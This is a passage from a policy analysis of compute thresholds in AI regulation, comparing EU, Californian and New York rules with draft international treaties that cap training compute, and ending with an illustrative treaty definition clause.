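The main objection to compute thresholds, wherever they are set, is that training compute is an increasingly poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The first of two reasons is that better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro from benchmark scores. The model came out later than those Epoch AI used for comparison, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

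As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold could soon correspond to a higher level of capability than it did originally. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by using 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The new model would be far below the American threshold.

More efficient training seems to call for lower thresholds, while the EU dispute is mostly about raising one, because the two positions assume different purposes for the threshold. If a law is meant to catch models that can do a particular kind of damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute. The EU defines its stricter class by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models use more compute. A legislator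 who wants to serve both purposes needs more than one compute threshold, or a test of capabilities alongside a single threshold.

The second reason is that more of the computation now takes place after training. A model can reason for longer before it answers or make several attempts at a problem. It can also become more capable when a developer connects it to tools and stored information and lets it work through a task in many steps. *Beyond Training* concludes that, because of such changes, training compute no longer determines capability among the most advanced models. The paper cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

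The usual reply is that a compute threshold is only a first filter. It picks out a small number of models that deserve a closer look, early enough for the developer to plan for it. Evaluations, risk assessments and monitoring then show how dangerous each model is. *Beyond Training* accepts this use and calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), scholars, AI developers and governments have all backed such a threshold. In the public consultation described in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, participants generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes but disagreed about the role training compute should play.

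The reply works better for the EU than for the American states. The EU can correct the filter's mistakes in both directions, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such procedure. Their definition of a frontier model excludes a foundation model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations even if tests show that it is dangerous, and includes a harmless one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. Because the duties in these laws are light, including a harmless model imposes a fairly small burden, but a dangerous model below the threshold is still not covered.

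The EU's second stage also has a weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as systemic risk. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the AI Act turns uncertainty about these models into a flexible legal category and leaves private companies to make key decisions about its content. If he is right, the companies help set the standard for examining the models that the filter selects.

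Even a rough filter needs accurate figures. The open letter that Uuk describes points out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including the reported compute.

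## How draft international agreements define and limit training compute

Accurate compute figures would matter even more under a treaty that banned training above a compute limit. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several such agreements, but none is in force. They mainly aim to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at every cognitive task, so they ban the largest training runs instead of attaching duties to them.

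### The proposals and their thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set compute thresholds, and the others focus on verification.

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In this draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes national limits followed by an international agreement. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, is a plan for responding to the risk of human extinction from AI, and is meant to work for at least 20 years. The fourth proposal in the survey bans training above 10^25 FLOP.

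The survey does not include the older draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), but the table does because the draft is written as a full treaty.

| Proposal | Banned above | Regulated above | Limits on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP: developers must show that they follow safeguards | None, but states report large concentrations of chips |
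| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: licence | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: reporting | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, reporting above 10^18 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP: report and approval before training | Clusters above 16 H100 chips only in monitored facilities |

Koopmanschap and Barten classify Aguirre's lower thresholds as licensing thresholds, but his text requires only reporting and registration at 10^25 FLOP and bases licences on what a system can do.

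The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues deliberately set theirs below the leading models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In a post, MIRI argues that the limit should start low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. The low limit is also meant to allow for better algorithms, which, by an estimate MIRI cites, cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year.

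Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP was higher than the compute used to train any model when he wrote. He uses the cap as a backstop against superintelligence and relies on liability and safety regulation for less extreme systems. Miotti's figure rose a thousandfold, from 10^24 FLOP in the 2023 treaty to 10^27 in *A Narrow Path*. At Epoch AI's rate, the largest training runs would have grown only about tenfold in the year and a half between the two, so their growth explains little of the increase.

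### What counts as training

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition resembles the one in the US reporting rule proposed in 2024, and is more exact than Executive Order 14110, which did not define training.

The draft articles are also more exact about what counts as an operation. Developers can store numbers with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and chips work faster with fewer bits. Under the draft, a developer calculates both the actual number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and reports the higher figure. The articles do not give a conversion rate, but counting one 32-bit operation as two 16-bit operations would fit the way the draft measures chips. On that basis, 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers count as 1.2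 × 10^24, which is over the limit. A run of 1.2 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers is also over the limit, because the actual number is higher than the 16-bit equivalent. The EU guidelines count every floating-point operation equally, so the 32-bit run would count as 6 × 10^23 under them.

The compute used to generate synthetic data probably does not count, because generating text does not optimise any parameters. The compute used to train a teacher model does not count toward a distilled student's total either. But a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP has to give inspectors access to all its training code and data. The inspectors could see that another model wrote the data and refuse permission for the run. California's SB 53 has the same gap but no comparable safeguard.

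Miotti leaves much more undefined. His thresholds refer to "the compute required to develop" a system, but the treaty does not define development or training, so development could include experiments and data generation. "Required" could even mean the smallest amount that would have been enough, instead of the amount the developer used. He defines FLOP as 32-bit operations but gives no way to convert the 16-bit and 8-bit operations common in AI training. In a forum post introducing the treaty, a collaborator on it expressed interest in follow-up work to describe the compute limits in more detail.

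Aguirre's definition is the broadest. He starts from a model's output and counts every earlier computation that could have changed it, including data preparation, training and computation by other models. Developers must assume that a computation had an effect unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise. He stops counting back at the point where a person significantly changed the input, and he excludes the training of rejected trial models.

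### Whether stages add up

Under Aguirre's definition, Company A's large model from the earlier example has a total of 1.11 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than under the EU guidelines because the reward model's training also counts. The two definitions differ more on A's distilled model. Under the EU guidelines, its total is 5 × 10^24 if it is a separate model. Aguirre's definition also counts all the compute that went into the teacher, for a total of 1.16 × 10^26.

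Counting the training compute of models that generate training data closes the distillation gap in the American state laws, but it creates a problem with public text, because much of the internet now contains writing by language models. Under a literal reading, a developer that trains on such text has to include the training compute of every model that wrote some of it. If ten models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each contributed, they would add 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap, to the total for even a tiny new model. The EU guidelines avoid this by exempting public synthetic data.

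Aguirre's text is also inconsistent about what the cap covers. His main provisions limit the compute behind any *output*, which includes running the model, while his example of the cap limits training compute. A model that took 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP to train and used another 2 × 10^25 to solve a hard problem would comply with the training limit, but its output would exceed the output limit.

Scher and colleagues apply their thresholds to each run and have no rule for adding runs together. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then do five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. The total would be 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, above the main limit, although no single run exceeds its own limit.

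Such splitting is hard to do unnoticed in the example because every run is above 10^22 FLOP, so American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve it in writing. Developers need no permission for runs below that level. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP on an existing model would total 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the post-training limit, and the developer would not have to report any of them. The draft's general ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI" might cover deliberate splitting, but inspectors would first have to discover it.

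### Further training of existing models

The separate post-training limit is for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large improvements. The draft therefore treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, including resumed pre-training.

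The limit of 10^23 FLOP is fixed, like the one in SB 1047, but 300 times lower. The draft puts DeepSeek-V3's original training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit allows about 3 percent of that amount. The EU's one-third test would allow 10^24 FLOP.

The wording is broader than this purpose requires because it bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, including one on a new model. A developer that used 2 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training could not use the same amount for reinforcement learning, even though the total would be well below 10^24 FLOP.

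The other proposals do not use a separate number:

- Aguirre adds the original model's compute to the modifier's. A company that fine-tuned a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP with only 10^22 would have to report the combined total. SB 53 could reach the same result on its broader reading.
- *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, whatever compute they take. This would cover cheap but effective changes, though someone has to judge in advance whether a change will make the model more capable.
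- Miotti bans the possession and use of models above 10^24 FLOP, as well as their development. Fine-tuning them would therefore be illegal at any scale. The treaty does not explain how to make people give up copies they have already downloaded.

### Why some drafts also limit hardware

A government can't see from outside how much compute another country's training run uses, but it has a better chance of finding the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore require every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was more than 6,000 times higher.

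The two limits work together because the hardware limit makes a large secret run very slow. If 8-bit training runs at half the chips' peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They need only 73 days to reach 10^23, so the hardware limit does much less to prevent secret violations of the post-training limit.

It also depends on inspectors finding hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 H100s, although they base this figure on a single analysis. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. The table extends the calculation to hidden clusters of different sizes.

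| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |

A ban at 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce than one at 10^24, because a cluster small enough to hide would need decades to reach 10^27. The lower limit leaves a wider safety margin if dangerous models turn out to need little compute, but 1,000 hidden chips could exceed it in under two weeks. MIRI accepts that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips, but gives more weight to the safety margin. One reader of its post objected that if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, enforcing a limit would be impractical and a plan should not depend on it. Scher and colleagues respond to the same worry by also restricting research into better algorithms,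 a far more intrusive rule than a compute limit.

Aguirre would limit speed for a different reason, to restrict how fast an AI system can think and act after training. His limit of 10^20 FLOP per second applies to a model in use and equals the peak 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. None of the domestic laws in the earlier sections sets such a limit.

### What the drafts take from domestic law

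*A Narrow Path* requires a licence, and Aguirre requires reports, at 10^25 FLOP, which is also the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Aguirre describes Executive Order 14110 as slightly weaker than his rule because it started at 10^26. His speed limit uses the same number as the order's cluster threshold, but the order applied it to hardware for training. Scher and colleagues adapted their definition of AI from an American bill to protect whistleblowers, and concede that the definition may be too broad. Their draft includes narrow systems, which SB 53 leaves out by covering only foundation models, but it lets the coalition's technical body grant exemptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology.

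That body's director could also change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. This procedure would be faster than any of the domestic ones and, unlike the pending FRONTIER Act, would let regulators lower a threshold as well as raise it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires an estimate of a run's total FLOP before it starts, but its articles on definitions and training set no method or margin of error. If the estimate could be off by 30 percent, the margin the EU allows, a run planned at 9 × 10^23 FLOP could use 1.17 × 10^24. Such an error might delay a notification in the EU, but under the treaty it would decide whether the run was legal.

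Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules for advanced AI, building on domestic laws instead of writing a new definition. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. Governments might find this easier to accept than a ban, but the agency would have to standardise how countries count compute, or the same model could be covered in only some countries.

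## Which features of domestic definitions would work in a treaty

Domestic laws use compute thresholds to decide which companies have duties such as reporting, and a company covered by mistake usually loses only time and money. A treaty limit, by contrast, forbids a training run or requires foreign inspectors to approve it, and the parties may distrust each other. A state that wrongly concludes that another has broken the limit may abandon the treaty and start a large run of its own, while a state that misses a violation will not know that the treaty has failed.

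Domestic systems can correct mistakes. Before the European Commission rejects a provider's argument that its model presents no systemic risk, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. But no regulator or court has the authority to settle such questions between the United States and China. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, either country could veto the technical body's decisions, so a dispute about counting could go unresolved indefinitely.

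Scher and colleagues point out that international agreements often use numerical caps because these prevent disputes over what vaguer language means. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a cap prevents disputes only if both sides measure the same thing. Company A's project in the earlier example comes to between 7.0 × 10^25 and 1.18 × 10^26 operations, depending on the definition. Two states could apply a limit of 10^26 in good faith and disagree about whether the project was legal.

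### Cumulative counting

A treaty needs to count compute cumulatively, because developers could otherwise stay within the limit by splitting their training into several runs. The count would have to include all of a model's training, whoever did it. Suppose a company in one country trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and gives the weights to a company in another, which adds 6 × 10^25. Neither company has exceeded the limit, but the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, which does. SB 53 leaves it unclear whether the second company must count the first company's operations. A treaty could avoid this question by making each state responsible for any run on its territory that takes a model over the limit, wherever the earlier training happened.

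This works only if a reliable record of past training accompanies the weights. Many existing models have no such record, and outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two. The parties could list an agreed figure for each important existing model in an annex, even if some were rough. They would also need a default for unlisted models of unknown origin. The safest default is to treat such a model as already at the limit, which would give its owner a strong reason to produce records.

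### Lists of what counts

The EU guidelines are the most useful of the domestic texts as a starting point for a list, because Annex A.1 settles specific cases such as discarded synthetic data and merged weights. It leaves all other cases to a general rule that a regulator applies. A treaty could keep the general rule for inclusions and make the list of exclusions complete, so that any operation not on that list counts.

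Inspectors would also have to be able to check the exclusions. The EU excludes failed experiments if their only benefit is what people learn from them, which an inspector could confirm only by knowing how the developer used the results. The EU also excludes recomputed activations, so a developer's chips can perform more operations than the EU counts. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations by the EU's count and repeats every forward pass to save memory. Its chips perform about 1.2 × 10^26. If the limit were 10^26, inspectors who measured the chips' activity would find that the run exceeded it, even though the run was legal by the developer's own calculation.

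*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting the operations that hardware actually performs, including theoretically unnecessary ones such as multiplications by zero. This suits a treaty well because it brings the legal count closer to what an inspector could measure.

Excluding the compute used to train teacher models, as the EU does, would do less harm in a treaty than in a domestic law. If the treaty bans models above the limit, developers can't legally train a new teacher above it. But existing models above the limit, of which there would be dozens if it were set at 10^24, could still supply training data for new ones. A treaty would need a separate rule on training with their outputs.

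### Estimates before training

Advance estimates of training compute would work well in a treaty, and the draft by Scher and colleagues already requires them. In the EU, a provider whose run exceeds its planned compute must notify the Commission but can keep training. A treaty would have to treat the estimate as a limit, and the developer should have to stop at the declared total unless inspectors approve a higher one.

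Training rarely goes to plan, so inspectors also need a way to deal with small changes. Under the draft, the technical body would approve a set of modifications in advance, and the developer would report each one when making it. The body could also order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities.

A domestic regulator can keep a company's plans confidential, but a treaty declaration reveals to a rival state the size and timing of a project that may have military value. Under the draft, the declaration also includes the training code and data. States may therefore accept advance estimates more readily if inspectors see the details at the training site and report only the total compute and their conclusion to the other parties.

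### Relative tests for modifications

A treaty that counts training compute cumulatively has less need for a relative test like the EU's one-third rule. If a model's training has used 9 × 10^25 operations and the limit is 10^26, 10^25 remain for further training, whoever does it.

A relative test could still apply to models that were already above the limit when the treaty began, but it would give the largest allowance to the models that had used the most compute. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and a third of that is 1.5 × 10^26, more than the treaty in this example would allow for an entire new model.

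To work in a treaty, the test would need an agreed compute figure for each original model, one baseline for a whole chain of modifications, and a fixed ceiling. The fraction adds little once there is a ceiling. A fixed allowance is simpler, as long as it covers the total compute of all later training. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead limits each training run separately.

### Revising the number

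The Commission could raise its indicator for general-purpose models tenfold in about three months because it set the indicator in its own guidelines. States that have accepted one limit are unlikely to let an international body impose a very different one.

But a limit that nobody can change would lose much of its value. At the rate of algorithmic progress MIRI cites, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to keep the same ability out of reach. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds and accounting standards every three or six months, which is far too often for national parliaments to ratify each change.

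One solution is to let a technical body update the counting rules and, in an emergency, temporarily lower the limit, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Longer changes to the limit would need the main parties' consent. The treaty would also have to cover training runs in progress when the limit changes. If the limit fell from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations when a model had already reached 7 × 10^25, the developer would be over the new limit without having broken the old one.

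Raising or lowering the compute limit may not be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on large pre-training runs but says much of the danger is likely to come from post-training or from running existing models. The revision procedure should therefore also let the parties change what the limit covers.

### Who bears the uncertainty

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^26 operations and accepts the EU's error margin of 30 percent. A developer declares a planned total of 8 × 10^25. The true total could be as low as 5.6 × 10^25 or as high as:

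8 × 10^25 × 1.3 = 1.04 × 10^26

The developer has made an acceptable estimate, and its run may still be illegal.

If developers had to declare only runs that they expected to exceed 10^26, inspectors would never hear about this run. A treaty therefore needs a declaration threshold well below the limit. Of the four proposals with numerical limits in the survey by Koopmanschap and Barten, three also set a lower threshold for reporting or approval, each at a hundredth of the compute level that is banned. With a gap that large, developers would still have to declare a run close to the limit even if their estimate were off by 30 percent.

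A lower declaration threshold brings the run to the inspectors' attention, but they still have to decide whether it can go ahead. If the developer bears the uncertainty, its declared total plus the margin has to stay within the limit. For a limit T and a margin m, the highest permissible declaration D is:

D = T ÷ (1 + m) = 10^26 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25

The planned run at 8 × 10^25 would then have to be made smaller or estimated more precisely. If the accusing state must allow for the uncertainty instead, a run counts as a breach only when even its lowest plausible total is above the limit. With the same margin, an estimate would have to exceed 1.43 × 10^26 to prove a breach.

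| Margin of error | Highest declaration certain to be within the limit | Estimate above which a breach is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 9.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 10 percent | 9.1 × 10^25 | 1.11 × 10^26 |
| 30 percent | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.43 × 10^26 |

Before training, the developer should probably bear the uncertainty. Otherwise a state could plan for the top of the range and far exceed the limit without giving anyone proof. Developers would also have a reason to measure well, since one that reduces its error from 30 to 5 percent can plan a run almost a quarter larger. After training, an accusation could end the treaty, so the accusing state should need stronger evidence. An estimate between the two figures in the table would then justify an inspection but not a finding of breach.

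The treaty also has to specify what the error margin is a percentage of. The EU's margin is 30 percent of the reported estimate. If it were 30 percent of the true total, a declaration of 8 × 10^25 could conceal a true total of 1.14 × 10^26, and the highest safe declaration would fall to 7.0 × 10^25. The EU also requires only that the estimate be accurate in the provider's "best judgement", but rival states would need to agree on how to calculate the error.

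### Features that fit badly

**Rebuttable presumptions** would fit a treaty less well than joint exemptions. In the EU, the Commission decides whether a provider has rebutted the presumption of systemic risk, but a treaty may have no judge whom both sides trust. Evidence would also be a problem, because a state might understate what its model can do, and before training there is no model to test. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead allows joint exemptions, which either of the main parties could veto. Under the same draft, unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, and the clause gives no way to rebut this.

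**Revenue and cost tests.** A government laboratory may have no revenue, so SB 53's $500 million test would put it in the lighter tier however large its models were. Costs are hard to compare between countries because a state can subsidise electricity, build its own chips or set its data centres' prices. Casper and colleagues recommend separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would trigger duties. They argue that this makes the rules harder to game and that each threshold helps correct errors in the other. That is a good argument where a regulator can audit invoices, but a foreign inspector has less reason to trust an invoice from a state-owned supplier. Unexplained spending could still be a reason to investigate.

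The EU's duties mostly concern models that a provider places on the market or uses in its business. A treaty limit is meant to stop a model from being built, and an army or intelligence agency would never put its model on the market. The limit therefore has to apply to training itself.

SB 53 doesn't define "material" modifications, but a California court can eventually decide which ones qualify. Under a treaty, each state could interpret the word narrowly for its own developers and broadly for its rival's. Counting the compute used for every change to a model's parameters would avoid this dispute, and very small changes would barely affect the total.

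The last poor fit is the reliance on companies' own figures, which every domestic regime shares.

### Checking self-reported compute

Ansari found no independent checks on the accuracy of reported compute figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. Regulators also had no technical way to tell whether a company had disclosed every relevant run, or had avoided the threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread across several places.

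The study rates 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use and how well they would suit different kinds of agreement. Most methods that are ready now suit domestic rules. For example, cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative data centres, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

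Several of the methods a treaty most needs are still at the research stage. With on-chip metering, a chip would count its own operations, and its owner couldn't secretly alter the count. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. With proof-of-training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and a record of the training data used. Inspectors then repeat parts of the training and check that they get the same result.

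Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. Physical inspection, the main exception, is possible today and suits a treaty, but it takes a lot of staff and doesn't provide continuous monitoring. These ratings are one author's reading of published research, with no formal survey of experts, and secret work may be further along. But Ansari found no functional prototype of on-chip metering in that research, so a treaty signed soon could not rely on it.

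The methods don't have to be impossible to defeat. Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware, which a state could not break into without leaving traces that inspectors might later find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes a similar approach to inspecting nuclear facilities.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also draws on the IAEA, which checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. For compute, a declaration is correct if the declared run used the declared number of operations, and complete if there were no other runs. The paper describes the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that lacks formal verification and that states have notoriously violated.

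*FLOP around and find out*, a post on an online forum, makes some progress on checking correctness by estimating training compute from a chip's power draw, memory use and network traffic. The median error was 10.4 percent on ordinary pre-training jobs, well within the EU's margin. On jobs the author designed to deceive the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.69 × 10^26 operations appear to use just under 10^26. The method was calibrated on pre-training, so it may be less accurate for reinforcement learning.

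Checking that declarations are complete is harder, because inspectors have to find runs that nobody declared. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, an open language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have been trained covertly as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Training across distant data centres is also becoming more practical, and companies have already pre-trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way. A treaty would therefore need a register of chips and a way to find missing ones, which no domestic definition of training compute provides.

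Self-reports would still be useful in a treaty, although without inspection they mainly show what a state is willing to admit. A detailed declaration gives inspectors specific claims to test, such as the number of chips and the length of the training run, and a false claim is evidence of cheating.

### Simple or comprehensive definitions

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, argues for a simpler count in its issue brief *Measuring Training Compute*. It would leave out recomputed activations and discarded versions of a model, and allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. If a developer made several versions of one model that exceeded the threshold, it would report only the best one in a given period, such as six months. The forum argues that assessing every version would be very expensive and add little information.

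Casper and colleagues argue for counting nearly all the compute a developer uses to produce the finished system, including compute for generating data and training teacher models. They warn that developers will move work into whatever the definition leaves out. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that helped to train it. They would exclude openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Developers would have to justify their exclusions and estimates in an itemised report that a regulator could audit.

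The choice of principles could decide whether Company A's large model would be legal under a limit of 10^26. The forum's principles would exclude the company's failed experiments and probably its reward model, for a total of 9.8 × 10^25. The forum's brief does not address synthetic data, which would raise that total to 1.10 × 10^26 if counted. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, the total would be about 1.16 × 10^26 if the company's evaluations served only to reduce risk, and 1.18 × 10^26 otherwise.

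A simple definition is easier for two states to apply in the same way, and it requires them to reveal less. Casper and colleagues accept that detailed reports could expose sensitive information, which is more serious when a rival government reads them. Their exclusion for safety work also depends on a developer's purpose, which foreign inspectors would struggle to judge. But a treaty gives developers and states a stronger reason to look for gaps than a reporting law does, because without a gap they would have to give up the training run.

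The best compromise for a treaty is probably a broad count with very few exclusions. "Every operation used to develop the model" covers more than California's definition and leaves less room for dispute. If negotiators find the resulting limit too strict, they can raise it, which is safer than excluding a type of computation that developers could then expand.

The compute used to generate synthetic data would still be difficult to count. Generating training text uses chips in much the same way as answering users, so inspectors might not know how much of this work to count. They could estimate a minimum from the synthetic text in the training data, but this would leave out the compute used to generate text that the developer discarded. Developers would have to log data generation separately, and inspectors would have to compare the logs with the chips' total activity.

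### An illustrative definition clause

The outline below shows one way these choices could fit together. Its wording is not taken from any existing treaty or proposal. The limit of 10^26 matches the worked example, and a lower limit would need smaller figures throughout.

| Illustrative wording | Note |
|---|---|
| 1. No party shall conduct or permit training that takes a model's total above 10^26 operations. | The limit applies to training, so it covers government projects and models that nobody sells. It has no cost or revenue test. |
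| 2. A model's total includes every operation that anyone has used to develop it, and to develop any model whose weights it builds on. | The total belongs to the model and covers synthetic data, reinforcement learning and failed experiments. The parties would still have to agree how to assign research that serves several models. |
| 3. One addition or one multiplication is one operation, at any numerical precision. Repeated calculations count each time. | This brings the count closer to what inspectors could measure. Unlike the EU guidelines, it includes recomputed activations. |
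| 4. The total excludes only: (a) answering users; (b) tests whose results no one uses in training; (c) producing data that was public at least 12 months before development began; (d) training a separate teacher model that is itself within the limit. | The list is complete. The 12 months make it harder to avoid the count by publishing synthetic data just before using it. Casper and colleagues suggest a similar rule, with six months as an example, for resources that the developer itself released. |
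| 5. An annex lists existing models and their agreed totals. For a model already above the limit, no version may include more than 10^24 operations of later training. | The allowance is fixed and covers a whole chain of modifications. Developers could use such a model as a teacher only with the inspectors' approval. |
| 6. Before any training that will take a model's total above 10^24 operations, the party shall declare the planned total, the chips, the method of calculation and the margin of error. The developer shall stop at the declared total unless inspectors approve a higher one. | The declaration threshold is a hundredth of the limit, as in three of the existing proposals. |
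| 7. The declared total plus its margin of error shall not exceed the limit. The margin shall be at most 30 percent of the declared total. A finding of breach requires a total above the limit even after allowing for errors in the evidence. | The developer bears the uncertainty before training, and the accusing party bears it afterwards. |
| 8. Inspectors shall check that declarations are correct and complete, and may visit any site with chips above an agreed capacity. | Checking completeness requires a register of chips and the power to inspect undeclared sites. |
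| 9. A technical body shall review these rules every six months and may lower the limit for up to 30 days. Longer changes require the consent of the main parties, who shall also decide whether approved runs may continue. | The emergency period follows the draft by Scher and colleagues. |

Under this clause, Company A's total is 1.16 × 10^26 operations, because only its evaluations fall within an exclusion, so it could not carry out the project as planned. With a 30 percent margin of error in its compute estimate, it would have to cut its compute by about a third, to 7.7 × 10^25 operations. With a 5 percent margin, an 18 percent cut would be enough.
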